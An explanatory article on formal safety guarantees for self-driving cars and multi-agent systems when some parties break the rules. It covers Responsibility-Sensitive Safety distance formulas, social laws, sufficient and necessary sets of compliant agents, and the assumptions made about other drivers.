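# Formal safety guarantees for autonomous agents when some parties do not follow the rules

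## How rule-based safety models work and what they prove

A rule-based safety model is a set of explicit rules with a proof that following them prevents a specific harm under stated assumptions. Engineers write such models for autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions among others they do not control. For a self-driving car, the rules might set a minimum following distance or require yielding at a junction, and the harm might be a collision. Designers of exchange protocols, auctions and negotiation procedures prove similar results about harms such as theft or a bad bargain.

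Nearly every such proof also requires something of the other parties, who fall into three groups. A compliant party follows the rules, using the agreed parameter values (reaction time, braking strength and so on). A non-compliant party is bound by the rules but breaks them, through error, choice or malice. A party outside the rules is one that the rules do not bind or do not describe, such as an animal or a small child.

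The theory is most developed for road traffic, where the usual reference is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* at Mobileye, a company that builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page lists a Chinese industry standard that bases its principles of safe planning on RSS.

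### Why no car can be safe on its own

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, has no absolutely safe action, because it can't prevent a collision if those cars close in. Forbidding the car to enter such positions would mean keeping it parked, because they occur on every highway with more than two lanes.

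Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that counting accidents instead of proving safety fails for rare events. They put the human rate at about one fatality per million hours of driving, and they suggest that society will want machines to do a thousand times better, or one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even that much driving would be weak evidence, because a car that has an accident with probability *p* in each hour still has at least an *e*⁻² chance, about 13.5%, of a clean record after 1/*p* hours. A car that never crashes would have the same record. They also hold that any change to the planning software restarts the count.

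This is a good argument against relying on mileage alone. It doesn't show that a car with a safety proof will achieve one fatality per billion hours, because the proof covers only part of what can go wrong. The RSS paper separates functional safety (whether the hardware and software work without faults) from nominal safety (whether the decisions are safe, assuming everything works). The RSS rules concern nominal safety, and a car whose planning follows them perfectly can still crash because a sensor missed something.

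### The duty of care and the five rules

Human drivers get boxed in too, and the law does not hold that against them. It requires people to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. This duty of care is part of tort law, which deals with wrongs between private persons. The most litigated tort is negligence, the careless injury of one person by another, and someone who sues for it must show that the defendant breached that duty.

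The negligence standard is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case, in which a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself, tried to reduce the risk and made it worse. The fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable, because the test was what a reasonable person would have done. Under the same standard, a defendant who took reasonable care is not negligent, however bad the injury.

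Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines "reasonable" in numbers beforehand, whereas lawyers usually settle what it means case by case after an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the model as a formal version of one interpretation of the duty of care, and they set three tests for it. It should agree with how people understand the law. It should be useful, which rules out, for example, a car that changes lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust at all, because such a car would block traffic. It should also be possible to verify efficiently, without tracing how a harmless-looking move now might lead to a crash much later. A proof about the model cannot establish whether a court would accept its interpretation of the law.

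The interpretation starts from five informal rules, here slightly reworded:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The right-of-way rule is the least obvious. Under RSS, a green light gives a route priority over routes with a red light, so a car on it may normally assume that the others will stop. But if a car whose light is red is stuck in the middle of the junction, an approaching car with a green light must brake if it has enough distance, whereas a naive rule would blame whoever had the red light. The same idea covers pedestrians who step out without priority while a car still has room to stop. The last rule governs evasive action to avoid crashes that others have set up, so it matters most once somebody has already misbehaved.

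### A condition to check now, and a response

Safety cannot be proved from informal rules, so RSS states them more precisely. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) defines a safety rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The condition mentions only present quantities, such as current positions and speeds, so a car can check it at once. The proper response is a control strategy that the car can carry out, typically until it comes to a halt. RSS requires this response once the distance between two road users is no longer safe.

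Whenever the condition holds, the proper response, carried out from that moment, must avoid a collision. Checking the condition now is therefore enough to show that the response will keep the agent from colliding later. The condition plays the same role as a precondition in program verification, which guarantees that a piece of code will run correctly.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can support safety proofs even for cars whose planning software nobody can fully analyse. Engineers can wrap that software in a simplex architecture, in which a complex controller drives while a simple monitor watches the safety condition. When the condition is about to fail, the monitor hands control to a baseline controller that only carries out the proper response, and it hands control back once there is a margin again. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) notes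 that proofs are feasible because neither the condition nor the response refers to the vehicle's inner workings. Only the monitor and the baseline controller need verifying. The rules give no protection in driving scenarios they leave out, and Hasuo expects that covering every scenario will take an enormous effort.

The boxed-in car shows that no condition on one vehicle's own state can guarantee safety by itself, so the proof must also limit what the other vehicles may do. Such a limit is called a behavioural assumption. Hasuo treats the five rules as a contract that each participant must keep and may assume the others keep. He therefore asks for two proofs for every safety rule. The safety proof may use the contract as an assumption about the other vehicles. The responsibility proof shows that a car following the rule keeps the contract itself, which entitles the others to rely on it. He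 admits that the responsibility proof is informal for now, because the five rules are informal.

Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each car's safety depends on the good conduct of the others. This apparent circularity does not invalidate the argument, because each party guarantees its own conduct, which it can control, and the absence of collisions follows only when all the guarantees are combined.

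Other contracts make weaker assumptions. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which also defines a contract as a pair of assumptions and guarantees, assumes that other drivers often, but not always, obey traffic law. This assumption is more believable for human drivers but provides a weaker basis for a proof.

### The safe following distance

The simplest case is a single lane with one car behind another, both moving forward. The worst thing the front car can reasonably do is brake hard without warning. The rear car needs a moment to react, during which it may even be accelerating, and then it brakes more gently. The safe distance is the smallest gap that survives all this:

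$$d_{\min} = \max\{0,\; R + B_r - B_f\}$$

$R$ is the distance that the rear car covers while it reacts, $B_r$ is the distance that it then needs to brake to a stop, and $B_f$ is the distance in which the front car stops:

$$R = \rho\,v_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 a_{\max,\text{accel}}, \qquad B_r = \frac{u^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}, \qquad B_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ while it reacts, so it may be travelling at $u = v_r + \rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ when it starts to brake. Once it responds, it must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder, and Hasuo takes this rate to be the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The rear car must expect the front car to brake at up to $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.

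In this example, both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Hasuo quotes the other values as an example: a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

| Part of the formula | What it measures | Metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 \times 0.3$ | Travel at the original speed while reacting | 9.00 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times 0.3^2$ | Extra travel from accelerating while reacting | 0.09 |
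| $30.6^2/(2\times 4)$ | Rear car's braking distance, from 30.6 m/s | 117.05 |
| $-\,30^2/(2\times 8)$ | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −56.25 |
| Total | Safe distance | 69.9 |

At that speed, 69.9 m is about 2.3 seconds of travel, slightly more than the two-second rule taught to learner drivers. Only 9 m of it comes from the reaction time. The rest comes from the difference between the two braking figures, so the distance depends heavily on the choice of parameters.

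The German traffic code already contains a similar rule, requiring a gap "large enough that one can stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly". *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's driving decisions against formalised traffic rules, turns this rule into a formula with the same reaction term and braking distances as RSS, but leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the figures above, this reading of the code gives a gap of 65.3 m, about 4.6 m shorter than the RSS distance.

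If the rear car's braking figure is below the front car's, comparing stopping distances is enough, because the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. Hasuo's proof shows this by going through the possible ways the two speeds can evolve. The result can fail when the rear car brakes harder. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 17.6 m, but the cars would have to get 20.7 m closer before their speeds matched. They therefore collide about two seconds after the front car starts to brake, with the rear car doing about 17 m/s and the front car about 12 m/s. The RSS paper notes that a robotic car could have a higher value for its own braking than a human driver. Anyone who sets that value above the front car's needs a different formula.

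### The proof for one lane

Keeping a safe distance at one moment doesn't prove that a car will never hit anything, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction over time. They call a moment dangerous if the gap is less than the safe distance. The proper response then allows the rear car to do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. After that, it must brake by at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ for as long as the situation stays dangerous. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not set off.

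The proof builds a sequence of moments, each of them not dangerous, with no collision between one and the next.

- The sequence starts when the rear car first sets off. It has hit nobody yet, and because the proper response forbids setting off in a dangerous situation, the moment is not dangerous.
- Now take any moment in the sequence and look for the next time the situation turns dangerous. If there is none, the proof is finished, because two cars cannot touch without first being too close.
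- If there is one, the gap at that instant has only just reached the safe distance. The formula already allows for the hardest braking permitted to the front car and for the slowest response permitted to the rear car. So no collision happens before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped.
- If the gap is safe again, that moment is the next one in the sequence. If the rear car has stopped, the next one is when it sets off again, which it may do only when the situation isn't dangerous.

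Because the argument repeats for as long as the cars drive, a rear car that always responds properly never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ and doesn't reverse. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the absence of collisions in this direction of travel with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. If the guarantee fails on a real road, the cause is therefore more likely to be a false premise than an error in the algebra.

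### From one lane to the whole road

On a road with several lanes, cars can also hit each other sideways. RSS defines a safe lateral distance in much the same way, as one that leaves some minimum gap if both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then correct. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars that were already side by side must stop moving towards each other, and a car closing on another from behind must brake.

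With these definitions, the one-lane induction carries over to roads whose lanes all share the same geometry. In Lemma 5, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all the cars on such a road comply with the basic proper response at all times, there are no collisions. They call this result utopia, and a later corollary extends it to places where road users cannot all see one another. In the same paper, they also use "utopia" for the claim that a self-driving car among human drivers will never be in an accident, which they reject at the outset.

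The proof is manageable because it handles cars two at a time. Every collision in the model is between two cars, so if no pair ever collides, the road is safe. A car also works out its proper response to each neighbour separately. Each response limits the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. With ten neighbours, the car makes ten small checks instead of one calculation over everything that eleven cars might jointly do.

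This works only if the separate duties never conflict. With the parameters above, a car in the middle of a queue must, after its response time, brake by at least 4 m/s² because of the car ahead and by no more than 8 m/s² because of the car behind. It can do both. But if cars also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, the middle car might have to accelerate and brake at once. A theorem about what happens when everyone complies would then be worthless, because compliance would be impossible. RSS leaves the duty out for this reason, so some of the gaps in its rules exist because filling them would break the proof.

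*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) gets an all-comply result in a different way. Its cars move on a grid, take turns, and settle conflicting lane changes by giving priority to whichever car has waited longest. Each car always has a backup plan of braking as hard as possible to a stop. The protocol permits only moves that cause no collision and leave every car's backup plan safe, so if all the backup plans are safe at the start, they remain safe after every move.

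In the same paper, Cai and colleagues note that cars that never moved would satisfy the safety theorem, and the same is true of RSS. They therefore also prove that every car eventually reaches its destination, though only in sparse traffic, with too few cars to fill the smallest loop of the road network. They observe that RSS does not guarantee progress. In 100 simulated runs on each of three maps they saw no collisions, but every simulated car followed the protocol, so the runs don't show what happens when a driver doesn't. The model also assumes faultless communication between cars and leaves out pedestrians and cyclists.

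Lemma 5 covers what happens if everybody complies, but not whether they do. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) separates the lemma that there is no collision if all vehicles comply from the claim that all vehicles do comply. The lemma can be proved mathematically, but the claim depends on the people and machines on the road. Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect a world with no accidents, because other vehicles may break the rules, especially those with human drivers. He thinks there is still a way to tell who was at fault.

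That is a different promise from the one in Lemma 5. It is easy to slide from one to the other, and the word "guarantee" covers at least four:

- An all-comply guarantee is a promise that the harm will not occur if every party complies.
- A one-sided guarantee is a promise to a compliant party that holds whatever the other parties do.
- A threshold guarantee is a promise that holds as long as a stated number, share or set of parties complies.
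- A no-fault guarantee is a promise that a compliant party will not be the cause of the harm, though it may still suffer it.

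## Working out whose compliance a guarantee depends on

A guarantee that assumes every party follows the rules no longer applies once any party breaks one. Its proof often supports a stronger claim, because some breaches can't lead to the harm the guarantee rules out. Finding that claim means checking, for each possible set of parties, whether the harm is still impossible when only those parties comply. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several robots or programs act in a shared environment, have developed definitions for this and shown how hard the checking is.

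### Social laws

In this field, a social law is a set of rules that a designer fixes in advance. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with a hundred or so robots and many different programmers. No single programmer could control all the robots, and robots that negotiated every encounter would get little else done. A convention such as keeping to the right avoids head-on collisions without central control or negotiation.

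Shoham and Tennenholtz define a constraint as an action paired with a condition that makes the action illegal, and a social law as a set of constraints. A law against all movement would prevent every collision, so they also want the law to be useful. The designer marks the states a robot may need to reach. The law is useful if a robot can always get from any marked state to any other by legal moves, whatever the other robots legally do. Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the designer only has to do it once.

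Their simplest traffic law, for robots that cannot sense one another on an *n* × *n* grid, requires every robot to keep moving along one fixed loop through all the grid points. The robots advance in step, so none catches another, and each reaches any destination within one lap of *n*² steps. A more flexible law, for fewer robots that can sense their neighbours, adds only about 2*n* steps to the number each robot would need if it were alone.

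Both results hold only "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Under the loop law, one robot that stops is enough to cause a collision, because the robot behind cannot see it. Shoham and Tennenholtz end by asking how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents. There is reason to expect rogue agents when different designers build the agents, because some of them may see a law as irrational (Tennenholtz 1998).

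### Sufficient and necessary sets

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, turned the question about rogue agents into one that a computer can check. They model a system as a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is a possible move, labelled with the party that makes it, and parties move one at a time. The rules make some arrows illegal but must leave at least one legal arrow leading out of every state.

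If everyone complies, all the illegal arrows disappear from the diagram. If only the parties in a set *C* comply, only their illegal arrows disappear, and everybody else can still make any move at the worst possible moment. Write $K$ for the system, $\eta$ for the rules, $\varphi$ for the objective (such as "no crash ever happens") and $K \dagger (\eta \upharpoonright C)$ for the diagram that remains when exactly the parties in *C* comply. Then *C* is sufficient if

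$$\text{for every } C' \supseteq C:\quad K \dagger (\eta \upharpoonright C') \models \varphi$$

and *C* is necessary if

$$\text{for every } C':\quad K \dagger (\eta \upharpoonright C') \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; C \subseteq C'.$$

A set of agents is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whether or not other agents do. It is necessary if the objective holds only when all its members comply.

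Whether every larger set of compliant parties also needs checking depends on the objective. An objective such as "no crash ever happens" does not need the extra check, because removing arrows cannot create a crash. But "it stays possible to cross the bridge" can fail when more parties comply, because their compliance may remove the last arrow that leads across. A guarantee of progress as well as safety therefore requires checking the larger sets too.

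### Three cars and a one-lane bridge

Suppose car A comes to a one-lane bridge from the west, and cars B and C come from the east. The cars move one at a time, and the harm is a crash on the bridge between cars from opposite banks. Here are two candidate rules:

- **Waiting rule:** do not drive onto the bridge while a car from the other bank is on it.
- **Reversing rule:** if you and a car from the other bank are both on the bridge, back off it. (Assume that a car which does this always gets clear in time.)

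With three cars there are eight possible sets of compliant cars.

| Cars that comply | Crash excluded by the waiting rule? | Crash excluded by the reversing rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| A | No | Yes |
| B | No | No |
| C | No | No |
| A and B | No | Yes |
| A and C | No | Yes |
| B and C | No | Yes |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes |

The waiting rule guarantees safety only if all three cars follow it, so the only sufficient set is all three, and each car is necessary. If A alone breaks the rule, it can drive on while B is crossing and hit B, even though B is following the rule.

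With the reversing rule, two cars can crash only if both break the rules. Every crash involves A, so safety is guaranteed if and only if A complies or B and C both do. No single car's compliance is necessary, because these two sufficient sets have no car in common.

If the cars must follow both rules, the results are the same as for the reversing rule alone. So a rule about what to do after another party breaks a rule can shrink the set of parties a guarantee depends on. If A and B both back off while C keeps driving, though, C may hit B from behind, and the table leaves out that crash because it covers only the harm it names.

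Ågotnes and colleagues give an example that falls between these two. Four people share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Person *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn, and the objective is that everyone keeps getting what they need. If *a* or *b* breaks the rule, the other may never get the printer, so both are necessary. They aren't sufficient on their own, because *c* and *d* could keep both scanners forever, but adding either *c* or *d* is enough.

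For an objective like "no crash ever happens", the largest necessary set is the intersection of all the sufficient sets. This can fail for objectives about what stays possible.

### Counting compliant parties

A designer often knows roughly how many parties will comply, but not which ones. Ågotnes and colleagues call a set of rules *k*-sufficient if compliance by any *k* parties is enough to achieve the objective, and *k*-necessary if compliance by fewer than *k* never is. Rules that meet both conditions are *k*-robust, meaning the objective holds exactly when at least *k* parties comply. The resilience of the rules is the largest number of non-compliant parties they can always tolerate. In a system of *n* parties, *k*-sufficiency is a threshold guarantee that allows for *n* − *k* non-compliant parties.

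A headcount of compliant parties can hide the fact that a few matter far more than the rest. On the bridge, the waiting rule is 3-robust and has a resilience of 0. The reversing rule is 2-sufficient, so its resilience is 1, but it isn't *k*-robust for any *k* because with one compliant car, the outcome depends on whether that car is A. The printer rule has a resilience of 0 because *a* and *b* are indispensable, even though *d* can safely break the rule if the others comply. If *a* leaves the building, any two of the remaining three people are enough, and the rule becomes 2-robust.

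Papers differ on what *k* counts. In the definition above, *k* is the number of parties who comply, but a 2026 paper by Fernandez and colleagues describes *k*-robustness in terms of the number who fail to. Writing out "any 45 of the 50 parties" is safer than relying on the label.

### Writing the condition as a formula

Some guarantees hold under any of several combinations of compliant parties, which a single list or number can't describe. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They define Norm Compliance CTL to state such conditions. It extends computation tree logic (CTL), a standard language for claims about what must or can happen over time.

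The extension describes sets of parties by predicates. For example, supseteq(*C*) is true of any set that includes all of *C*, and geq(*k*) is true of any set with at least *k* members. Predicates can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". If *P* is a predicate, ⟨*P*⟩φ means that, for at least one set that fits *P*, φ holds when that set complies. [*P*]φ means that this is true for every set that fits *P*.

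| Claim | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| *C* is sufficient | [supseteq(*C*)]φ |
| *C* is necessary | [¬supseteq(*C*)]¬φ |
| Any *k* parties are enough | [geq(*k*)]φ |
| φ holds for the sets that fit *P* and for no others | [*P*]φ ∧ [¬*P*]¬φ |

The last formula specifies exactly whose compliance the guarantee depends on, which an all-comply guarantee does not. For the reversing rule, *P* is supseteq({A}) ∨ supseteq({B, C}), meaning that the complying parties include A or include both B and C. Every pattern of safe and unsafe sets has a predicate that fits it, since in the worst case one can list the safe sets one by one, but the list may grow exponentially with the number of parties. *NORMC*, by Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes, describes a program that checks formulas of this logic automatically.

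Once a formula in this logic assumes that a party complies, the party complies from then on, so the logic can't represent a driver who follows the rules only until another driver cuts in front. It also treats all breaches alike, so following a car a metre too closely and driving through a red light both make a driver non-compliant.

In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues rank breaches by severity and check whether a property holds as long as nobody commits a breach above a given level. In their example, a patrol boat, a helicopter and a drone guard a stretch of sea. The system can tolerate a drone that gives away its position, but must not let an intruder go both unintercepted and unreported.

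### How hard the checks are

In general, it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a set is sufficient, whether it is necessary, whether any *k* parties are enough, or whether a predicate describes exactly the right sets. A counterexample to such a claim is easy to confirm, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Ågotnes and colleagues also consider the designer's problem of deciding whether any rules exist for which a given set of parties, known to be reliable, is sufficient. This is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is harder still under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

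Most safety guarantees are of the easier kind. If the objective is that some harm never happens, one check of the diagram with only *C* complying shows whether *C* is sufficient, and it takes time polynomial in the size of the diagram. Finding the necessary parties takes one such check per party. A party is necessary if the harm is possible when only the others comply, because no smaller set without that party could prevent it either.

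Showing that any 45 of 50 parties are enough could still mean checking all 2,118,760 ways to choose the other five. The diagram can also grow exponentially with the number of parties. Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014), in *Big, but not unruly*, avoid this growth where the parties are interchangeable, meaning that the outcome depends on how many of them take each action, not on who does. For a fixed number of actions, checking then takes time polynomial in the number of parties, even if the rules forbid different things to different parties.

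### What later work means by "robust"

Recent research on verifying social laws mostly uses "robust" in another sense. *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) defines two kinds of robustness. Under rational robustness, all agents can carry out their own plans without getting in each other's way. Under adversarial robustness, each agent reaches its goal even if all the others try only to stop it. Even adversarial robustness depends on every agent's compliance, because it assumes the others cannot take actions the social law forbids. It covers opponents who are hostile but law-abiding, such as a driver who obstructs others without breaking any rule.

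An ordinary planning program can verify a social law by searching for a failure. It looks for one plan per agent such that each plan works when its agent acts alone, but some ordering of their combined actions ends in a failed action or a deadlock. If no such set of plans exists, the law is robust. *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents* (Tuisov and Karpas, 2020) extends the method to agents that change their plans along the way, and *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) uses it to search for robust laws automatically.

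Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, allow for actions with uncertain results. For each agent, they compute the reward it could expect if the others stayed passive, and the worst reward it could get when every agent follows an individually optimal plan. They define α as the lowest ratio of the second reward to the first across all agents. If α = 0.8, every agent gets at least 80% of what it could expect with the others passive, provided that all agents obey the law and plan in this way.

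One of their examples shows how much depends on the proviso. Two agents start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and want to swap places. Without a law, neither can be sure of avoiding a collision. If a law allows only clockwise moves, both arrive safely. But if one agent goes anticlockwise, they meet at the same corner on the first move, and the agent that obeyed gets nothing. So α measures how much a law-abiding population loses by not coordinating further, and a high value is not evidence that the law still protects agents when one of them breaks it.

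### How fast an all-comply guarantee loses coverage

Suppose each party complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* comply is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half at 69 parties. The table also shows how much more likely a guarantee is to apply if it can tolerate a few breaches.

| Parties | All comply | At most one breaks the rules | At most three do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
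| 10 | 0.904 | 0.996 | over 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.911 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.736 | 0.982 |

For 100 parties, a resilience of three raises the coverage from 37% to 98%. The 0.99 probability that a party complies also has to refer to some period or occasion. If it covers one hour, and each hour is independent, the probability that 50 parties all comply for ten hours is less than 1%.

The independence assumption is often wrong. A hundred cars with the same software may all fail on the same day because of the same bug. The chance that all of them comply would then be 0.99 instead of 0.37, but in the remaining 1% of cases none would comply, so a threshold guarantee would fail too. Weather, a bad batch of sensors and drivers who copy each other's speeding have similar effects. Dependence can also make full compliance less likely. If exactly one of the 100 parties is breaking the rules at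 any moment, each can still comply 99% of the time, but they never all comply at once. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance that all parties comply could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99 for 100 parties, and from 0.5 to 0.99 for 50.

A guarantee proved separately for each pair of parties, like the RSS theorem for cars, loses much less when one party doesn't comply. A hundred parties form 4,950 pairs, and one non-compliant party belongs to 99 of them, or 2%, so the guarantee still holds for the other 98%. If each party complies independently with probability 0.99, both members of a pair comply with probability 0.98, however many other parties there are. A compliant car with ten neighbours has a 90% chance that all ten comply, and its guarantee doesn't depend on cars elsewhere in the city.

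This works as long as a breach affects only the pairs that include the car that committed it. If C crashes into B, B may stop far more abruptly than braking could stop it. A, driving behind B at the correct distance, may then hit B even though both followed the rules. C's breach made B move in a way that violates the behavioural assumption A relied on.

### The "Vision Zero" estimate

In *Vision Zero*, Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) propose a driver-assistance system that brakes gently as soon as the distance to the car ahead becomes unsafe, well before an emergency. A later version, with cameras all round the car and a detailed map, would enforce the full set of RSS rules. They estimate that this version could eliminate roughly 99% of car accidents if every car had it.

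The 99% estimate is based on the assumption that the system fails in one of every 100 dangerous situations, for instance because of faulty brakes or a car that the sensors missed. It appears to be what is left after subtracting that 1%. It is compatible with the figure of 0.37 for 100 parties because 0.37 is the chance that nobody breaks the rules, whereas 99% is a share of accidents. The 99% makes sense only if a failure in one place leaves other cars' protection intact.

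The estimate also assumes that the driver stays active and responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an accident in one of every 100 dangerous situations "a very bad result" for a self-driving car. Here the human driver keeps such situations rare, and the system handles most of those that still occur. If drivers relaxed and got into twice as many dangerous situations, about 2% of today's accidents would remain instead of 1%. More would remain if system failures and crashes were both concentrated in fog or darkness, or if many drivers switched the system off, as the design allows. The 99% figure is a projection. For comparison, *Vision Zero* cites an insurance-industry study of real crashes in which cars with existing collision warning and emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

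The assumption that every car has the system matters more for some accidents than for others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that an induction like the one for a single lane can show that a car with the braking system never hits the car in front, if it starts at a safe distance and the front car keeps to the assumed braking limit. Under those conditions, the rear car's compliance is enough to prevent the crash. If a random half of all cars had the system, it could prevent up to about half of front-to-rear crashes. If a harm can be prevented only when both cars comply, the same half of the fleet would protect only a quarter of encounters.

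## Choosing what to assume about the other parties

Whether a driver complies depends on numbers that someone has to choose. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets the rear car's safe distance by assuming that the front car will brake no harder than a fixed limit. A higher limit covers more of the braking that happens on real roads, but it also lengthens the safe distance, which makes the rear car less useful in traffic.

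Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the safe-distance formula puts no limit on how hard the front car can brake, it treats every car ahead as stationary, and traffic cannot flow normally. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, removing the 8 m/s² limit on the front car's braking increases the required gap from 69.9 m to 126.1 m, or 4.2 seconds of travel.

The rear car can't find out how hard the car in front can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, explain that most cars aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that better brakes or tyres, low tyre pressure and even the strength of the driver's leg can raise the figure. To rule out every rear-end crash, a self-driving car would always have to assume that the car in front has the best brakes on the road, such as a race car's. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level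 Approach* (2020), which argues in favour of RSS, calls this safe but not very useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

How boldly a car may act also depends on what it assumes other drivers can do. *Inter-Triggering Hybrid Automata* (Ozay, 2020) separates how aggressive a car expects its neighbours to be from how agile it expects them to be. A car that expects aggressive neighbours has fewer positions it can count as safe, while one that expects agile neighbours can cut in closer because it relies on the driver behind to react in time.

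### Any movement that physics allows

The most cautious proof assumes the other parties may do anything their vehicles can physically do. If it succeeds, it gives a one-sided guarantee, which no breach by anyone else can invalidate. On a single lane, the only drawback is a longer following distance. The 126.1 m gap protects the rear car even if the car ahead stops instantly, though not if something throws that car backwards.

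The proof fails in dense traffic, as in the example of the boxed-in car. If all the surrounding vehicles are trying to hit a car, it will probably have a collision every few seconds, according to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022). Ozay gives the example of a crash that no controller can prevent, in which a very slow car suddenly cuts in right in front.

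### Any movement that the law allows

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich assumes only that other road users obey traffic rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and colleagues, 2020) defines legal safety to mean that autonomous vehicles never cause accidents, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

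The car checks this while it drives. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, give the reason: there are too many traffic situations to verify them all beforehand. The check has three steps:

1. The verifier computes all the space that each other road user could occupy over the next few moments.
2. It removes the parts that they could reach only by breaking traffic rules.
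3. It accepts the planned trajectory only if that trajectory stays clear of what remains. If the plan fails, the car carries out a fallback, such as braking to a safe stop.

The second step is difficult because another car may be in a legal place that it could have reached only by an illegal route. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a method that encloses the set of all legal behaviours more tightly than cutting away forbidden regions does, which gives the autonomous car more room to find a safe trajectory.

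Legal safety covers many things that "reasonable" drivers rarely do, such as any lawful lane change at any moment. TUM (2020) quotes Althoff as saying that in simulations the safety module prevented accidents without any loss of driving performance. The developers ran these simulations themselves and used everyday traffic, so the result gives little information about how well the module prevents accidents when other drivers break the law.

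The method also has technical limits. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) say in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* that it and RSS can cover a period of one or two seconds. The computed regions overestimate where others can go, and the overestimate grows with time. Someone must also turn traffic law into formulas, and the law leaves some numbers open. For example, the German rule on following distance allows for sudden braking but does not state how hard. *SanDRA*, which uses this kind of verification, therefore limits its guarantee to behaviour that fits both the assumed traffic rules and the modelling assumptions.

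### What a standard calls reasonable

A third approach is to agree on what drivers can reasonably expect of one another. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 2846 in April 2022. IEEE (2022) describes it as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in safety models for automated driving. The standard is still active. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment, 2846a, was released as an approved draft in May 2026 and adds scenarios and types of road user. IEEE 3321, a companion document from April 2025, gives guidance on applying the assumptions.

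The standard requires developers to state their assumptions about other road users, but it does not prove that a vehicle is safe. In its project text for the amendment, IEEE warns that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only assumptions about motion and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. For instance, the standard does not specify how the assumptions should depend on where a vehicle is meant to drive.

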